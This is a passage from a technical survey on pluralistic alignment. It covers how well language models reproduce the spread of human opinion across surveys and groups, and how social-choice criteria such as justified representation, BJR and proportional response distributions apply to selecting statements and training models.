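Evidence about whose opinions post-training favors is less consistent. Santurkar and colleagues found that AI21's feedback-trained model matched much the same groups as the base models did. Durmus and colleagues were surprised to find that the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on which countries' opinions their model resembled.

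### Reading probabilities, sampling answers or asking for percentages

A model's score can depend heavily on how the evaluator obtains its response distribution. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three methods: reading the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, having it write 30 answers in one reply, and asking it to state the percentage of people who would choose each option. The study steered models toward groups such as Democrats, using questions from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey about which books people would read. The table shows the average total variation between GPT-4's distributions and the groups' real answers.

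| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 0.550 |
| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 |
| Equal shares for every option (no model) | 0.363 |

GPT-4 therefore did much worse than a blind guess by one method and much better by another. Making the letter probabilities less extreme cut its error to 0.273, so much of the error came from overconfidence.

A simpler test shows the same weakness. Meister and colleagues told a model how often a biased coin lands on heads, then asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to heads and tails were far from the correct ones. It came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages.

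Meister and colleagues conclude that using the probabilities a model assigns to answer letters has made models look worse at matching opinion than they are. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) therefore uses the percentages a model states. But these measure whether the model can predict public opinion. A model could correctly state that 38% of Americans want abortion to be illegal in all or most cases, yet favor legal abortion whenever a user asks for its view. The model's own answers are better evidence of what users get.

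The percentages a model states and the probabilities it assigns to answer letters often favor different answers. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked three models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from particular countries would. On average, the two methods had different top answers on 37% of questions. Stated percentages scored higher on OpinionQA's formula (0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 to 0.80) because they were more spread out, as real opinions are. They were no better overall at identifying a country's most common answer.

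Letter probabilities can depend on the order of the options. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) avoided this by having models answer in their own words, as if in an interview, and using another language model to sort the answers into the survey's categories. They compared base models with their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions about the economy, and also asked both versions to state percentages. Error is again measured as total variation, averaged over the general public and six groups.

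| | Error of generated answers | Error of stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |

Post-training made both models better at estimating opinion as percentages but much worse at reproducing it in generated answers. A smaller pair, with 7 billion parameters, showed the same decline in generated answers but no improvement in the percentages. The post-trained models gave repetitive answers even though the researchers had raised the randomness setting. Outsiders can't run this comparison on the strongest models because the developers don't release the base versions.

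### How recent models do

The best recent results come from asking models to predict opinion. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets, including OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Its score is 100 × (1 − D / U), where D is the total variation distance between the model's prediction and people's actual answers, and U is the same distance for a guess that gives every option an equal share. A perfect prediction therefore scores 100, and the equal-shares guess scores 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Giving models more computing time to reason didn't help.

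Hu and colleagues found that larger models generally scored better after *instruction tuning*, which trains them to follow instructions. But the tuning raised scores on questions where most people agree and lowered them on questions that divide people. An average over many questions can hide this weakness, which matters most on subjects where people disagree about what a model should say.

Newer models predict better. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 0.142, about 48% lower than the 0.271 from guessing that every answer is equally popular. The test used different questions from SimBench, however. Its survey dates from 2019, so some of the remaining error may reflect changes in public opinion since then.

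Errors are much smaller when a model starts from the national result and only has to predict how a group differs from it. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 this task. On one set of recent surveys, their error, measured by total variation, was 0.037 to 0.039. Repeating the national figure gave 0.051, and assuming that each group differed from the nation by as much as it had in the previous survey gave 0.041.

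Commercial interest is unlikely to explain Claude's good result, because Imam's company sells simulations based on a competing model, which did worse on this test (0.046). A bigger limitation is that 85% of the results were for questions that had appeared in earlier surveys. The test also does not show what either Claude model would answer if users asked it the same questions.

### Methods that narrow the gap

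Combining answers from many points of view can produce a more varied distribution. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) first have a language model choose characteristics relevant to a question, such as religion or education. Their system uses public statistics to combine these into demographic groups, then generates several perspectives for each group, since people with the same profile can disagree. A model answers the survey question from each perspective. The system averages the probabilities the model gives each answer letter, first within each group and then across groups.

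On GlobalOpinionQA, this method reduced Qwen3-14B's average Jensen–Shannon distance to 0.276. Telling the model only which country to represent gave 0.408. Modular Pluralism, an older method that averages the answers of models trained on text from different communities, gave 0.337.

Developers can also train a model directly on survey results. When Wu and colleagues tested this on new questions, it gave a distance of 0.217 for Mistral-7B, better than the 0.292 from their own method. But for Qwen2.5-7B it gave a distance of 0.539, much worse than the 0.394 from naming the country in the prompt.

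Wu and colleagues' system did slightly better when every group counted equally than when larger groups counted for more, even though its target was the opinion of the whole population. They found larger errors for the groups with more weight. The weights were also rough, because the researchers assumed that characteristics such as religion and education are independent of each other.

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) shows how much this kind of test favors averaging. The paper's method uses disagreement between simulated people to reach one well-calibrated decision. On GlobalOpinionQA, the method matched the surveys more closely than an unmodified model did, but less closely than averaging the simulated people's probabilities.

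These methods combine many answers into a distribution. To give users answers that follow that distribution, a developer would have to choose a perspective at random for each reply, so two people asking the same question could get opposing answers.

Other researchers have tried to change the model itself. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, trained three base models on data from more than 40 sources, including survey answers, individual preferences and random numbers. Each training example gives the model a description of a task and several answers drawn from the same person or process, in random order. To predict the first answer well, the model has to spread its probability across all the answers that fit the description. The trained models often matched distributions in new datasets better than the base models or their ordinary post-trained versions did.

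Liu and colleagues instead adjust the measurement by mixing a model's letter probabilities with its stated percentages. They choose the mixture so that the model's most likely answer usually stays ranked first. Across six models, the mixture's top answer matched that of the letter probabilities on 95.6% of questions, compared with 71.6% for stated percentages alone. Total variation from human opinion rose from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture describes the model more accurately, but it doesn't change the replies users receive.

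### From survey options to ordinary writing

Most users don't ask models multiple-choice questions, and Santurkar and colleagues left open whether their results would carry over to ordinary conversation. One of Durmus and colleagues' examples shows why they might not. When asked about sex between unmarried adults, the Anthropic model chose "Depends on the situation", which a multiple-choice test would count as a moral opinion, but it then added that as an AI system it doesn't make moral judgments.

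Studies of longer writing also find too little variety. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, had models review books that Goodreads users had already reviewed, then grouped sentences that made similar points. Some models covered nearly the full range of points people made, particularly with prompts designed to increase variety. But they still made the less common points too rarely, so their distribution of points didn't match people's.

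In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) tested five open models on creative tasks, including writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They counted a human passage as covered if at least one model passage was similar to it. At the higher of two randomness settings, the models covered 53% of the human passages on average. A second set of human passages, equal in size to the models' output, covered 89%. The gap was largest for the most unusual passages.

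These studies compare topics, plots and style more than political opinions, and the models in the fan fiction study were fairly small. Still, they suggest that the narrow range of answers isn't just a side effect of asking models multiple-choice questions.

### What a high score can hide

A high score may depend more on how a population's answers are distributed than on any resemblance between the model and the people. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their answers matched the percentages one Olmo model gave when it wasn't asked about a particular country. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. The researchers attribute this to Mongolians' answers being spread almost evenly across the options, as the model's were.

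Errors for different groups can also cancel out. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two options and two equal-sized groups, where the model answers differently depending on which group it is meant to represent.

| Share choosing option A | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Total variation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The model matches the whole population perfectly while reversing the opinions of both groups. If it instead chose A half the time for everyone, the overall match would still be perfect, but each group's error would be 0.3. No single response distribution can match both groups, so an evaluator who cares about matching each group has to decide whether the model should answer them differently.

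Models that do answer differently for different groups can get the size of the differences wrong. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' test, differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans were only about 70% as large in the base models' answers as in real people's answers. In the post-trained models' answers, the differences were about twice their real size, as one would expect from stereotypes.

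Checking more groups brings a statistical problem, because each group's opinion distribution is an estimate. If 60 people out of a random sample of 100 choose an answer, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. A model that matched the group's true opinions exactly could easily appear several points off. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to report group sizes and uncertainty alongside their scores.

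Even a small systematic error can leave out a minority entirely. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 70% of a group choose the first answer, 20% the second and 10% the third, while the model gives these answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. Total variation is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. A model that gave the three answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time would have the same total variation, but would give the third answer as often as the group chooses it.

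## Justified representation and stronger proportionality requirements

A model can match public opinion closely on average and still never give the answer that one person in ten would choose. Elections can similarly leave a large minority with nobody in parliament. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposed a pass-or-fail test for this problem, which applies to a slate of statements or model answers as well as to a committee of politicians.

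Suppose 100 people share a slate of ten items. Sixty approve the same ten items, and the other 40 all approve a different ten. Choosing the items with the most approvals would fill the whole slate with the majority's items. The result would be the same with a majority of 51.

### Who is entitled to a place

Let n be the number of people, k the number of places, Aᵢ the set of items that person i approves, and W the slate. W provides *justified representation* (JR) if no group of people N* meets all three of these conditions:

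- |N*| ≥ n/k (the group is large enough).
- ⋂ Aᵢ ≠ ∅, taken over everyone in N* (they all approve at least one item in common).
- Aᵢ ∩ W = ∅ for everyone in N* (none of them approves anything on the slate).

The threshold comes from dividing the places equally. With ten places for 100 people, there is one place for every ten people. If the population were ten separate groups of ten, each with its own favorite item, JR would give every group a place. A much lower threshold would sometimes be impossible to meet, because eleven equal groups of this kind could qualify for only ten places. Aziz and colleagues note that their proofs also work with the *Droop quota*, a slightly lower threshold of just over n/(k + 1) people.

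In the 60/40 example, a selection of ten majority items fails JR because the 40 people in the minority, who agree with each other, get nothing. A selection of nine majority items and one minority item passes.

JR counts a group as represented if just one member approves something on the slate, but it guarantees more than this to large groups because it also applies to every subgroup of at least ten. If ten of the 40 minority members approved nothing on the slate, the slate would violate JR, so at most nine can be left without an item they approve. This makes JR easy to check. For each item, an evaluator counts the people who approve it but approve nothing on the slate. The slate fails if any count reaches n/k.

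A slate that satisfies JR always exists, and Aziz and colleagues describe a simple way to find one. Their method chooses the item with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approves it, and repeats with the people who remain until the slate is full. To see why this works, suppose 100 people are choosing ten items, and ten people who all approve item X approve none of the items chosen. X had at least those ten supporters remaining at every step, so each chosen item must have had at least ten as well. The ten steps would then have set aside all 100 people, which contradicts the assumption that ten were left.

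In the 60/40 example, this procedure picks a majority item and then a minority item, which satisfies everyone, so the other eight places can go to any items.

### Coverage and its relation to JR

*Coverage* is the share of people who approve at least one item on the slate. It is 60% for the ten majority items and 100% for nine majority items and one minority item. *The Price of Justified Representation* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2021) points out that at least one slate with the highest possible coverage always satisfies JR, although requiring JR can reduce total approvals (from 600 to 580 here).

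But a high coverage score doesn't guarantee JR. Suppose ten people approve item X, and the other 90 form ten groups of nine, each with an item of its own. A slate of those ten items has 90% coverage but fails JR, because the ten supporters of X approve nothing on it. A slate of X and nine items that nobody approves has only 10% coverage, yet it passes, because no other group has ten members. Elkind and colleagues observe that if no group reaches the threshold, even a slate of items that nobody approves satisfies JR.

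JR is also weak when the slate is short. As in the earlier abortion example, a single answer passes if at least one person approves it. Suppose all 100 people approve the same answer, and each also approves another answer that nobody else does. A model that gives one of these unpopular answers still satisfies JR, because it leaves 99 people without an answer they approve and a violation requires 100.

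A slate of two can leave the group of 40 with nothing, but a slate of three has to include something for them. Under the Droop quota, a group can claim one of two places if it makes up more than a third of the population, so the 40 would get one. Evaluators who use short slates should therefore say which threshold they used.

### Giving larger groups more places

JR permits nine majority items and one minority item, but it also permits the reverse, where 40 people get nine places and 60 people get one. Aziz and colleagues proposed *extended justified representation* (EJR) to rule out both. EJR requires that, for every whole number ℓ from 1 to k, if at least ℓ × n/k people all approve the same ℓ items, at least one of those people must approve ℓ or more items on the slate. JR is the case where ℓ is 1.

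In the example, the majority has 60 people who agree on ten items, so at least one of them must approve six items on the slate. By the same reasoning, someone in the minority must approve four, so the two requirements together fill all ten places.

| Majority items | Minority items | Coverage | JR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% | Fails | Fails |
| 9 | 1 | 100% | Passes | Fails |
| 6 | 4 | 100% | Passes | Passes |
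| 1 | 9 | 100% | Passes | Fails |

*Proportional approval voting*, which the Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele proposed in the 19th century, always satisfies EJR. The first item on a slate that a person approves adds 1 to the slate's score, the second adds 1/2, the third adds 1/3, and so on. The sixth majority item adds 60/6 = 10 points, as does the fourth minority item (40/4). A seventh majority item would add only 8.6 points and a fifth minority item only 8, so the highest-scoring slate has six majority items and four minority items.

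EJR gives a large group several places only if its members agree on several items. If the 60 people had only one approved item in common, EJR could require only one place for them. EJR can also reduce coverage. In another example from Aziz and colleagues, 98 people approve items *a* and *b*, one person approves *c*, and one approves *d*. With three places, full coverage requires *c*, *d* and either *a* or *b*. EJR requires both *a* and *b*, which leaves one person with no approved item.

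In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues reject this way of counting for opinion statements because they want each person to have one statement that fits them well. Their requirement, *balanced justified representation* (BJR), matches each person to one statement, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down). A slate satisfies BJR if people can be matched so that no group of at least n/k people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating their own statements below it.

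BJR also rules out choosing nine majority items and one minority item in the 60/40 example. Each item can represent only ten people, so the one minority item can represent only ten of the 40 people in the minority. The other 30 must be assigned to items they don't approve, even though they all approve the same alternatives. The same problem arises with any split other than six majority items and four minority items.

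The two stronger requirements can still require different slates. Suppose a slate of two statements must represent two people. Each person rates a statement written for them 3, the one written for the other person 0, and each of two compromises 2. BJR requires the two personal statements, because each person then has one they rate 3. A version of EJR for ratings adds up each person's ratings of the whole slate, so it requires the two compromises, which give each person a total of 4 instead of 3. Fish and colleagues worry that adding up ratings this way would fill slates with vague, inoffensive statements.

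In other cases BJR gives a group less than EJR does. Suppose a slate has four places and the population is six people. Three people approve items P and Q, and two of them also approve R. The other three each approve one item of their own. A slate of R and those three items satisfies BJR, because only one person lacks an approved item and a violation requires two. But the three people who agree on P and Q are half the population, so EJR entitles them to two of the four places.

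### Using rankings instead of approvals

JR depends on where each person draws the line between approving and disapproving. *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* (Aziz, Elkind and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by applying the idea to rankings. A slate fails its requirement, *local stability*, if a large enough group prefers some item outside the slate to everything on it. The evaluator chooses how large the group must be, commonly more than 1/k of the population.

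Suppose each camp in the 60/40 example has a clear favorite among its ten items. Any nine majority items and one minority item satisfy JR, but local stability also requires the slate to include both favorites. Local stability doesn't give the majority extra places, because nobody can prefer a missing item once their favorite is on the slate.

Unlike JR, local stability is sometimes impossible to satisfy. A smaller version of Aziz, Elkind and colleagues' example has nine people in three equal groups, with five places to fill. Each group prefers its own three items to everything else. One member ranks them x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and the third ranks them z, x, y. Five places aren't enough to give each group two items, so some group gets at most one. If it gets only x, two of its members prefer z to everything on the slate, and two people out of nine is more than a fifth.

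BJR avoids this difficulty by counting a group's objection only if all its members rate the alternative above some common level and the statement assigned to them below it. It isn't enough for each member to like the alternative slightly better.

To select simulated viewpoints, *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats people and viewpoints as points in a space and defines proportional representation by the distances between them.

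### Writing a slate with a language model

A committee election starts with a list of candidates, but a language model can write any number of new statements. Fish and colleagues use this ability to construct a representative slate. Participants first describe their opinions in their own words. For 100 people and five places, the procedure then works as follows:

1. The model writes a statement intended to appeal strongly to at least 20 people. More precisely, it tries to make the 20th-highest rating as high as possible.
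2. The model predicts how each person would rate the statement.
3. The procedure adds the statement to the slate, matches it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, and sets those people aside.
4. It repeats these steps with the remaining people until the slate has five statements.

If the model did both jobs perfectly, the slate would always satisfy BJR, even when compared with statements that nobody has written. Suppose 20 people would all rate some statement at least 5. Before the step that first set any of them aside, all 20 were still available, so the model's statement at that step must also have had a 20th-highest rating of at least 5. The person set aside was among the 20 who liked it most, so they must have rated it at least 5. The 20 people therefore can't all rate their own statements below 5, as a violation of BJR would require.

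The argument uses only the order of the ratings, so the size of the gap between a 4 and a 5 doesn't matter. But it assumes that a 5 from one person means the same level of agreement as a 5 from another. Welfare functions based on the lowest rating also need this assumption.

The procedure also requires the model to consider everyone's opinions at once, which is impractical for a large population. Fish and colleagues prove that if the model can only consider groups somewhat smaller than n/k, no procedure can guarantee even JR. Their proof assumes an unrealistic set of statements, each of which appeals to an arbitrary group of people and nobody else.

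Real opinions have more structure. For example, a statement that appeals to people at both political extremes is unlikely to put off everyone in between. When the complexity of opinions is limited, the model can write statements from a random sample of the population and still satisfy BJR with high probability. The required sample size grows steeply with the number of places but doesn't depend on population size.

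### A test on abortion

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the procedure on abortion policy with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They recruited 100 US residents, chosen to reflect the population's gender balance and voting in the 2020 presidential election. Participants answered open-ended questions and rated how well each of five example statements captured their views, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

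To test the predictions, the researchers hid one of each participant's ratings and had GPT-4o estimate it from everything else the person provided. The estimates were off by 0.93 on average. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, which matters more because the procedure depends on order.

GPT-4o was good at writing a statement for a group of people with similar views but poor at identifying such groups. The researchers therefore used clustering software to form several possible groups, had the model write a statement for each, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

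Three of the final five statements favored abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 US residents then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each one to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well", the middle of the scale.

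A much simpler method came close to these strong results. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the participants' written answers and asked it for five representative statements, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings. The average rating was 5.15, compared with 5.31 for the full procedure.

The researchers also checked whether people would have preferred a statement from the other slate. The largest dissatisfied group had five people for the procedure's slate and nine for the simpler one, fewer than the 20 needed to violate BJR. But this check included only five alternative statements for each slate, whereas BJR covers every possible statement.

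### Sharing words and allowing for errors

Because statements vary in length, a group can get the right number of them without getting the right amount of space. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) therefore limits the total length of the slate and gives each person an equal share of the words. With 160 words and 80 people, each person's share is two words, so a 20-word statement needs ten supporters.

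An example with ten people illustrates the difference between JR and BJR. Nine hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite. A slate has one statement for each side, each taking up a tenth of the word limit. Everyone fully agrees with one of the statements, so the slate satisfies a version of JR adapted to length. But a reader could easily conclude that opinion was evenly divided. The corresponding version of BJR requires the nine people's opinion to take up nine-tenths of the limit.

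Boehmer and colleagues also calculate how much the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. Suppose its predicted ratings are wrong by at most β, and its statements fall short of the intended rating by at most δ. Suppose also that each statement attracts at least a share γ of the supporters that the best possible statement would. Ignoring mistakes about length, the guarantee then has two gaps:

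- It protects only groups that are at least 1/γ times the usual size.
- It allows their members' ratings to fall short by up to 2β + δ.

Prediction errors count twice because the model can underestimate how much people like a good statement and then overestimate how much someone likes the statement it gives them. If β and δ are both 1 and γ is 0.8, a group that would normally need 20 members needs 25, and the ratings can be three levels too low, which is half the range of the scale in the abortion study. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can avoid the 2β + δ loss in the worst case.

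The relevant error is the largest one, not the average, so β in the abortion study was at least 0.93 and probably much higher. With β that high, the formula gives little assurance about the slate, though people's ratings in the survey suggest it may still be good.

The new system, PROSE, can work from ordinary text without a special survey. Boehmer and colleagues tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on 41 people's suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 6, its slates received average ratings of 3.39 to 3.87, compared with 2.54 to 3.28 for four simpler methods. When the researchers took 100 statements that PROSE had generated along the way, 5% to 19% of them revealed a violation of the length-based BJR in its final slate, compared with 13% to 68% for the other methods.

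However, GPT-4o rated these slates rather than people, using a more elaborate prompt than the one PROSE used for its own predictions. The two sets of predictions had a fairly low correlation, even though both were meant to estimate the same people's preferences. At least one must often have been wrong, so the results are much weaker evidence than the ratings from people in the abortion study.

### Votes that nobody cast

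Existing platforms have a related problem when they choose among users' comments. On Polis, users submit comments on a policy question and vote on other people's comments, but few vote on all of them. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average participant in a Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing voted on about 5% of the 197 comments.

Knowing what share of people approve each comment isn't enough to ensure JR. Suppose half of users approve only comment 1 and the other half approve only comments 2 and 3, so all three have 50% approval. A slate of two must include comment 1, but the platform can't tell which comment that is unless it knows how the same users voted on at least two of the three. With hundreds of comments, few people will have voted on the right combination.

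Halpern and colleagues show that choosing in advance which comments to show each user can require an impractical number of users. They instead use earlier votes to decide what later users see. The platform starts with a provisional slate and shows it to new users alongside other promising comments. It then swaps comments to improve the slate's score under proportional approval voting. With enough users, the final slate satisfies EJR with high probability, even if each person votes on only a small share of the comments.

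The researchers tested a refined version of this method on 13 Polis discussions, with slates of five, seven and ten comments and 20 votes per person. In 83% of cases, it produced a slate that they could confirm satisfied EJR. Choosing the most approved comments did so in only 62%, even with access to every vote. A slate that failed the check might still have satisfied EJR, because the check was stricter than necessary. Some of the votes in the experiment weren't real, because the researchers had to use software to fill in those that Polis users hadn't cast.

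Such software typically predicts a person's vote from the votes of people who have agreed with them before. Remesh, a similar platform, also uses the text of the comments. A platform could fill in all the missing votes this way and then apply any voting rule, but Halpern and colleagues doubt that this would preserve a guarantee like theirs.

Rounding estimated approvals to yes or no can make a slate appear to satisfy JR when it doesn't. In the 60/40 example, suppose a slate contains only majority items, and the software estimates that each of the 40 minority members has a 70% chance of approving at least one of them. If the platform counts every probability above 50% as a yes, all 40 appear to approve something on the slate, so it passes JR. But if the estimates are accurate, about 12 of the 40 approve nothing on it. These 12 all approve the ten minority items, and a group of ten is enough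 to violate JR.

Errors can also make a group look more united than it is. If ten people each have an independent 70% chance of approving an item, rounding counts all ten as supporters, but the chance that all ten approve it is less than 3%. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Uncertainty* (2024) therefore keeps the probabilities and looks for slates with a high chance of satisfying JR.

Inferred votes also underlie the main results in a comparison by Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*. They used Remesh discussions in which Americans gave their opinions about protests, and counted any predicted approval above 50% as a yes. They then compared several ways of selecting opinions:

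- *Engagement* chooses the opinions with the most approvals.
- *Bridging* chooses opinions whose lowest approval rate in any political group is as high as possible.
- *Diversity* chooses opinions that together resemble as much of the full set as possible.
- Three other methods approximate JR, BJR, and a new version of BJR that avoids redundant opinions.

On the two questions that divided people most, the methods based on JR and BJR left the fewest people without an opinion they approved of when the slate was very small. BJR, the newer version, usually did best on slates of two or three opinions. Choosing by engagement did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse. Bridging did better than engagement but usually not as well as the methods based on JR. On somewhat larger slates, the diversity method sometimes left out fewer people than JR or BJR.

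Bridging can also favor a narrow range of subjects. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* describes a hypothetical forum for fans of two rival basketball teams, where the only posts both sides notice are about a player who has been on both teams. The paper proposes JR as a constraint, so that a platform can choose comments for civility or broad appeal as long as the slate still satisfies JR.

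Hafid and colleagues measured coverage, not whether each slate satisfied JR or BJR. Their written definition of BJR is stricter than the original because it requires a place for any opinion that at least n/k people approve, even if the slate already includes other opinions those people like just as much. In the 60/40 example, all 20 items would need a place on a slate of ten. But their methods only approximate BJR, and their coverage results don't depend on this definition. They found a similar pattern in data from an online UK citizens' assembly where every vote was real, so errors in the inferred votes are unlikely to explain their main findings.

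## Giving each preference its share in training and in random answers

Justified representation protects a minority by giving it places on a slate, so it offers little protection when a model gives each user a single reply. But a model that draws its replies at random can give each preference a share of the probability instead. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, it can give the first answer 60% of the time. Opinion matching has the same aim but relies on surveys, while training data usually consist of pairwise choices.

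Ordinary training doesn't divide probability this way. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, describe a population split almost evenly between two groups that prefer different answers. In the idealized versions they study, RLHF and Nash learning both always give the larger group's answer. If the split changes from 51–49 to 49–51, the model switches completely to the other answer.

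This version of RLHF has no penalty for moving away from the original model, and adding one makes the result less extreme. Under the formula that turned a 60% preference into an answer given 98% of the time, an answer preferred by 51% of people is given about 60% of the time. But the proportions still depend on how strongly the developers train the model, as well as on how many people prefer each answer.

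### Four requirements for a response distribution

Kim and colleagues assume that each person ranks all the possible answers. They look for a rule that turns these rankings into a response distribution and satisfies four axioms:

- *Monotonicity*: if some people move an answer up their rankings and change nothing else, its probability doesn't fall.
- *Pareto efficiency*: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model gives the preferred answer at least as often.
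- *Population-proportional alignment* (PPA): if a share w of people rank an answer first, the model gives it with probability at least α × w. The number α can vary between populations but must be above 0. When α is 1, every answer gets exactly its share.
- *Population-bounded manipulability* (PBM): if people with the same favorite misreport their rankings, they can't raise its probability above γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and the two constants add up to 1. A group can therefore make its favorite certain only if it includes everyone.

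Choosing a person at random and giving their favorite answer is a simple rule that satisfies all four. Social choice theorists call this *random dictatorship*. It is the main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which studies rules that give people no reason to misreport their preferences.

RLHF fails PPA and PBM, and Nash learning fails both and also fails monotonicity. RLHF fails because it picks the answer with the highest *Borda score* when annotators compare every pair equally often. An answer's Borda score is the average number of answers that people rank below it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) connects this score to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairwise choices without a separate reward model.

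Suppose 30% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. The Borda scores are 1.3 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.5 for C, so RLHF always gives A. If the 45% pretend to like A least, A's score falls to 0.85 and RLHF always gives B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people who understand how a developer combines their choices could influence the result in this way.

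### Estimating shares without group labels

Random dictatorship requires knowing people's favorites, which pairwise shares don't reveal. Kim and colleagues prove this with two populations of three people each.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First person's ranking | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Second person's ranking | B, A, C | A, B, C |
| Third person's ranking | C, A, B | C, B, A |

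In both populations, two people out of three prefer A to B, two prefer A to C, and two prefer B to C. But each answer is somebody's favorite in population 1, while B is nobody's favorite in population 2. A method that uses only pairwise shares must treat the two populations identically, so it can't give both the right proportions. The two populations that ranked six models in the earlier leaderboard example pose the same problem.

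Pairwise shares do set an upper limit on the share of people who rank an answer first. Those people prefer it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed the answer's lowest pairwise share. Kim and colleagues call this limit u. Here it is 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C. Their method makes each answer's probability proportional to its u, so A gets 50% and B and C get 25% each.

Every answer then gets at least its share divided by the sum of all the u values. In this example the sum is 4/3, so every answer gets at least three-quarters of its share. In population 1, B gets 25% instead of 33%, and in population 2, A gets 50% instead of 67%. No other method could guarantee more for both populations, because it would have to give A more than 50% and B and C more than 25% each, which adds up to more than 100%.

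A developer can calculate this guarantee from the pairwise data alone. With two answers, the u values add up to 1, so if the population splits 51–49, the method gives the two answers exactly 51% and 49% of the time. But the guarantee can be weak when there are many answers. Suppose ten answers tie in every comparison, so the method gives each one 10% of the time. Half the population might rank one of them first and the other half last, and that answer would then get only a fifth of its 50% share. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no method based on pairwise shares can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population.

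PPA also sets no upper limit on how often it gives an answer. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, 30% of people rank the answers A, B, C, 10% rank them B, C, A, 30% rank them C, A, B and 30% rank them C, B, A. Three times as many people rank A first as rank B first, yet the method gives A 23% of the time and B 31%. It gives B more often because 40% of people prefer B in its worst pairwise comparison, while only 30% prefer A in its worst.

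The method limits manipulation but doesn't remove the incentive for it. In the Borda example, B would get 36% if everyone answered honestly. If B's supporters pretended to like A least, B would get 45%, which is exactly their share of the population. In general, a group with share w can't push its favorite above (1 + w)/2, so a group of 20% can't push it above 60%.

### Trading proportionality for majority support

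Some developers may want the model to give the *Condorcet winner*, an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. No rule can always do this and satisfy PPA. If people split 60–40 between two answers, a rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner never gives the 40% the answer they prefer.

Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting, β, that adjusts the balance between the two goals. Each answer's probability becomes proportional to u × e^(βu), a form known as a softmax. At β = 0 this is the original method. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the answer with the highest u, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the three-person example, A's probability rises from 50% at β = 0 to 58% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 10.

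They tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 pairwise comparisons for each of 50 runs. They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on simulated preferences in three tests. In one, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colors. In another, the population split 80–20 over whether answers should suit a schoolchild or a PhD student, and in the third, it split 80–20 over whether answers should be friendly or unfriendly.

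The win rate in the table is how often people would prefer the method's choice to a random film or to the original model's answer. The last column is α, the smallest fraction of its share that any answer or group received.

| Test | Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Proportional (β = 0) | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| | RLHF | 0.78 | 0 |
| | Nash learning | 0.77 | 0 |
| Colors | Proportional (β = 0) | 0.62 | 0.09 |
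| | DPO | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Expertise | Proportional (β = 0) | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| | DPO | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Style | Proportional (β = 0) | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| | DPO | 0.85 | 0.38 |

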